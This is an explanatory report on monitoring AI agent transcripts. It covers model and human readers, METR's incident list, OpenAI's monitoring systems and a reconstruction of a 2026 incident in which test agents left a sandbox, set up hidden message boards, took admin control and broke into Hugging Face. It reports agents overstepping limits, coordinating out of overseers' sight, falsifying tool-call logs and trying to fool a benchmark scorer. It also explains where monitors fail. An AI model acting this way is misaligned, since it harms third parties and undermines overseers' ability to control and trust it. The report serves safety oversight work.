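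Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to find that the official TAU-bench agent came with a file of worked examples that included real test questions. They excluded all of the agent's scores, although they had already spent about $1,000 on running it.

Kirgis and colleagues later found more faults in TAU-bench Airline. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of failed runs, the airline's policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the test was to blame. After checking by hand, they concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

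The researchers then recalculated the chance that an agent would succeed in all five attempts at a task. The average over 13 models rose from 20.8% on all the tasks to 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The agents reliably solved the equivalent of 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and 10.0 of these were sound, so the flawed tasks had contributed almost nothing to the score. Since the models read only failed runs, this method could not reveal faults that let a wrong answer pass.

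GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the persuasion rubric showed that customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy. This result comes from only 13 tasks with simulated customers, but it still matters to an airline, whose real customers will also push for refunds.

### Agreement with human reviewers

The flawed tasks provide a direct comparison between model readers and people. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks by hand. The table takes the manual review by Kirgis and colleagues as correct:

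| Reader | Flawed tasks found (of 25) | Sound tasks wrongly flagged (of 25) | Agreement with the manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 20 | 4 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 | 72% |

The models missed less than Amazon's team but raised two to three times as many false alarms. Sonnet agreed with the manual review almost as often as the two human teams agreed with each other. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the question, which requires judging what counts as ambiguous. The comparison may make the models look better than they are, because Kirgis and colleagues began their manual review from tasks the models had flagged.

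False alarms were rarer in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of Docent's flags by hand and measured precision, the share of flags that were right:

| Question | Flags checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent break an instruction? (AssistantBench) | 49 | 87% |
| Did the agent choose the right tool but give it a wrong argument? (TAU-bench) | 36 | 94% |
| Did the agent produce the required files before reporting? (CORE-Bench) | 31 | 100% |

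On the flawed tasks, by comparison, precision was 66% for GPT-5 and 73% for Sonnet. A plausible reason is that judging whether a grade is fair takes more interpretation than checking whether a file was produced. Engineers can therefore expect more reliable answers if they ask about specific actions.

Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how much Docent missed, which would have required reading long transcripts in full rather than only the flagged passages. They compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 on the AssistantBench question and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two models can still miss the same thing, so high agreement does not prove that they are right.

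These precision figures come from tests in which the behaviour was common. A reader that wrongly flags 9 of 25 sound cases would be useless for detecting something that happens once in 1,000 runs.

### The cost of a model reader

Critics object that having a leading model read million-token transcripts several times can be too expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading is cheaper than running the agent again, but they give no figures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* contains enough data for an estimate. Its runs used 2.5 billion tokens in total, an average of about 115,000 each. At GPT-5's September 2025 price of $1.25 per million input tokens, reading one run would cost about 14 cents, compared with about $1.84 for running the agent. Reading all 2,184 transcripts once would cost roughly $310.

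This estimate leaves out the reader's output, which costs more per token. It may also count some text several times, because an agent sends its earlier steps to the model again with each call. Even so, a single reading probably adds less than a tenth to the cost of a run. Reading ten million runs once each would still cost a company about $1.4 million at that price.

### Reading a sample by hand

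People can recognise problems that nobody thought to put into a rule or a rubric, but they read slowly. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n randomly chosen runs contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, a reader needs:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 1,000, this gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,995 runs. The last column below assumes ten minutes per transcript:

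| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

To be likely to find a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs, someone needs to read about three times that many random runs, or 3,000. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. In a company with ten million runs, that could still mean almost 10,000 cases.

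The formula applies only if the reader recognises every example and the runs are a random sample. A reader who recognises only half of the examples needs about 5,990 runs instead of 2,995. If engineers read only the runs that failed, they will miss shortcuts like those Kapoor and colleagues found in successful runs.

A human reviewer can find many more bad runs in the same time if a model screens the logs first. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are bad, and the model flags 92 of them along with 1% of the others. A person who reads the 1,091 flagged runs will see 92 bad ones, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size.

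The eight missed runs are among the 98,909 that the model did not flag. A person would have to read about 31,000 of these for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Engineers can estimate the miss rate with less reading by adding transcripts they know to be bad and counting how many the model flags, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to include.

### METR's 44 incidents

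METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The cases include agents that broke out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment), gained permissions they should not have had, or made up results. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, collected the cases for its Frontier Risk Report on February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

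METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But METR found no agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 "if applied".

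This is good evidence that reading logs is worthwhile, but how METR collected the incidents limits what it can prove. An agent that had erased its traces would probably not be on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

The count of 44 incidents also doesn't measure how often such behaviour occurs. Only 18 come from METR's own evaluations, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on three of its models, and companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic may account for so many simply because it publishes more detail than its competitors.

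### Routine monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors the transcripts of the coding agents its employees use. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher, reports that the monitoring system covered 99.9% of this traffic. The main monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. The system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It had found agents trying to get around monitors and restrictions and to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or scheming in real use.

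The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system read tens of millions of transcripts in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from OpenAI staff testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. The system raised fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 transcripts, or about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. At the 0.4% false positive rate of Anthropic's auto mode classifier, ten million transcripts would have produced 40,000 false alarms, so OpenAI must be using a much higher threshold for alerts.

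Neither account includes the number of cases the monitor misses. OpenAI's main evidence is that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported independently, as well as others they had not reported. A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that this is a low standard because it does not test the monitor against an agent trying to evade it. The researcher replied that the monitor should detect an agent planning to evade it, since current models seem unable to control what they write in their chain of thought. The researcher added that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority.

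Another reader asked whether a scheming model would report a copy of itself. OpenAI partly addresses this by having several monitors, including older models, read each transcript. This helps only if the models don't share blind spots.

At that stage, the system reviewed actions after they had happened. OpenAI hoped that a faster version could eventually check them in advance.

A few months later, a different model, which works on its own for long periods, misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened during limited internal use and that OpenAI suspended access to the model. In one case, employees told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it got past its restrictions and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In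 another, it tried to reach other models' private solutions to a problem. The Indian Express reports that the model never openly stated this aim and that only a few isolated steps of the attempt were visible.

A monitor that checked one action at a time could easily have approved each of those steps. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole run as it happens. If it detects a possible attempt to bypass a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This approach falls between checking actions in advance and reviewing them afterwards, because the monitor can interrupt a long attempt before it succeeds.

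OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but doesn't give the number of actions or false alarms.

By October 2026, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes layered monitoring. Probes first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then examine the log of its reasoning and tool calls, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person.

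In September, a model in training used a configuration fault to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that the recorded activity contained enough evidence for an early warning. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test.

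### Recorded but not noticed

Finding an unexpected action can take far longer than 15 minutes. An OpenAI agent opened files in a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August, at least six weeks later. On 30 July, three to four months after the earliest breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests going back to April, though it must have discovered the breaches some time earlier. It is unclear from these dates whether the logs lacked the necessary evidence or whether nobody had read them.

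The cause is clearer in another case at Anthropic. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), an unofficial summary of an Anthropic risk report, describes a classifier meant to block conversations about biological weapons and similar dangers. From May 2025 to April 2026, it never ran on the conversations that Anthropic collected from contractors who gave feedback on its models. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. Somebody had used a setting, meant for internal tests, that turned off both the blocking and the labels that would have sent suspicious conversations to a human reviewer.

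Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 scanned them, and people read 62 flagged conversations that were not part of deliberate safety testing. They found no case in which the model had given an attacker usable help, but this is less reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed many bad conversations. Having people read a random sample would not have ruled that out either. Even if they found no bad conversations in a sample of 3,000, there could still be more than 100,000 among 133 million.

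For 11 months, a lack of alerts looked the same as a lack of problems. Engineers can tell the two apart by regularly sending a harmless test case through every part of the system. The test case should trigger an alert, so if none arrives, the monitor isn't working.

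## What the logs showed in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tools raised several alerts about agents in its security tests, and staff investigated the alerts. The agents still went on to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have since reconstructed the incident, each from different records.

### The incident in brief

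OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular weakness, which it has to use to obtain hidden data. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that they wouldn't mask what the models could do.

Some of the tasks seem to be impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some began leaving messages for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

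About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

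The agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July and copied some of its private code. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and a similar test.

### The warnings

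The agents had been using the package service to communicate since 12 May, when one of them left a note asking others to upload a missing file. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of warnings and responses:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | The report describes no response |
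| 27 June | A security tool flagged probing of the internal network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service. Staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

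The alert on 19 July came eight days after the break-in began and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

### Seen, unread and missing

On 27 June the staff on call knew that agents in a security test were communicating through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. More detailed logs would have changed their advice only if the extra detail had persuaded them that this was serious. They may have let it continue because a test of hacking ability is expected to produce alerts that look like hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning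 from its models or its employees. Readers therefore can't tell why the staff gave the advice they did.

On-call staff had found the message board more than a week before OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, but during the repair the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or appreciate its significance. The repair closed the weaknesses that had given agents control of the service but did not stop them from communicating, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had set up a new board.

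Other evidence existed, but nobody was looking for it. OpenAI had mainly monitored the chains of thought of the coding agents its employees use, and had monitored research work such as training and tests less closely. After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of past runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Counting only the total would have missed this change. OpenAI made these measurements after it had learned what to search for.

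Some information may never have been in the logs. Many agents used the same login for the package service, so if the service identified users only by login, its log could not have shown which agent did what. OpenAI is adding sensors to individual machines and introducing a common monitoring standard across its research systems, which suggests its earlier coverage was uneven. But missing data does not explain the decisions on 27 June and 5 July.

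The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* states that the agents hacked through systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. If OpenAI's account is right, this is an overstatement, because several employees had seen parts of the activity. No outsider has confirmed that account, and the independent investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

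### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

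The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and limited direct quotations from chains of thought to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that, when negotiating the text, they kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

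The Indian Express criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms of the investigation and restricting it to a single week. The criticism is largely fair: the agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. OpenAI did supply more data whenever the investigators pointed out that their set was incomplete, which is why they returned twice.

The investigators could not run the research model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This meant they could not repeat a task with one detail changed or compute the model's attention maps. All their conclusions about its behaviour come from written records.

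For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These are useful for following the attack but would exaggerate the share of agents that joined in. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the location of the main message board, whether or not the agent had attacked anything. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the original chains of thought.

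The second source was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, which agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling them, the investigators counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and couldn't reliably classify a few thousand more.

The same storage area held another 18.8 million entries that did not appear to be messages. On a first inspection, fewer than 5% of these looked like legitimate use, so this traffic would have been a poor baseline for a statistical monitor.

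### Tracing 100 messages

To estimate how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files. For each one, they searched the transcripts for the action that wrote it. A missing action meant that either the author's transcript was not in the set or it had a gap at that point.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of that activity, because most were missing some of what the agent had done. In a hypothetical case with 100 messages, investigators might find the actions behind 93 in the transcripts and trace another four to agents in the set whose transcripts had gaps. The agents in the set would then account for 97% of the messages, but the transcripts would contain the actions behind only 93%.

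A sample of 100 messages gives a rough estimate. If 93 matched, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 97%, which is still precise enough to rule out half of the activity being missing.

The method requires two records from different systems. It measures only what agents wrote on the main board, so it would miss any agent that read the board without posting, as well as some messages and files that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package service. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

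The investigators also used the transcripts to check the board. Some agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed. They could not rule out that one had, because agents had gained administrator control of the systems running the service by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board. An append-only copy on a separate system would have removed this doubt.

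### Defects in the transcripts

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget. The investigators developed their own method of estimating the times and tested it against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls. The estimates are probably good enough to show how activity rose and fell from hour to hour, but they may give the wrong order for two actions that happened a few minutes apart.

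Most transcripts also had small gaps. Some arose when an agent's working environment reset, which erased the most recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. Messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board, so some evidence missing from the transcript survived there. An unknown number of other transcripts seem to end too early.

Agents had falsified some tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI's report, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, but neither reconciles the claims, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published their own.

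### Doubts about the AI readers

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. A three-million-token transcript contains roughly 2.25 million words and would take a person about 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 195,000 hours.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often divided the work among many other agents. The $400,000 is about $300 per transcript, compared with the estimate of 14 cents for reading an ordinary benchmark run once. The incident transcripts were much longer, and the money also paid for analysing the message board and for experiments on all three visits.

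The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and left out the most important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand, but some errors went unnoticed for a while, and they expect others remain. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The material also confused the investigators, who thought until their third visit that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, meant a project stage, when it was part of an agent's name.

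GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous". The investigators worry that this made the agents' motives look better, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were. This bias affects descriptions of the agents' thinking more than simple counts, such as the number of transcripts containing a search term.

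Another difficulty is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught it if it had. Having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a partial check.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real signals from routine noise in its security data, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion took place largely over a weekend, so the company may have lost some time under the old arrangement.

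Like the investigators at OpenAI, Hugging Face used AI agents to read the evidence. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Wijk and colleagues encountered the same kind of filter with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave them access without it.

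The fuller timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. While stopping the intrusion, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. It rebuilt the timeline by matching the actions in those logs to records from its own platform. Its servers could have recorded only what reached them, not the agents' preparations on the outside machine.

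The activity was uneven from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts from the timeline, including 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, or 44% of the total. Fortune (2026) reports, from Hugging Face's account, that most actions failed. Anyone reading such a log has to find the few steps that mattered among thousands of failed ones.

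Hugging Face's records were much less informative about who had acted and why. On 16 July, the company did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the account where the agents had stored the files. The match between the two companies' evidence linked the incidents.

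The accounts still differ on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report likewise describes an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and within hours of starting the board they had found a way to produce the expected answers. They held back from using these answers because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

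Either motive could have led agents to the same datasets, so a list of their actions could not show which motive they had. The messages and chains of thought are better evidence, and they favour Wijk and colleagues' explanation. This evidence still calls for some caution, because a credulous model selected and summarised much of it.

### What OpenAI changed

As part of its response to the incident, OpenAI now applies layered monitoring to training and tests. It aims to extend this monitoring to all work in which a model has access to tools.

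OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This fits the replay described earlier, in which the alert came only after the agents had escaped from their sandbox. OpenAI dates the escape to 9 July. The new message board had opened the previous afternoon, so the agents would already have been communicating for hours by the time of the alert.

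The estimate also does not show how many false alarms the same settings would produce. The live alert in September is better evidence that the system can work, because it did not depend on hindsight.

OpenAI makes a similar claim for auto-review, a safeguard in its coding product Codex that has a second model check certain tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI already recommended auto-review to customers but had not applied it to the agents involved in the incident.

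OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity, and to reach someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This second rule could have made more difference than faster detection. On 27 June, staff confirmed that the agents' activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. Under the new rule, they would have had to justify letting the test continue. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.
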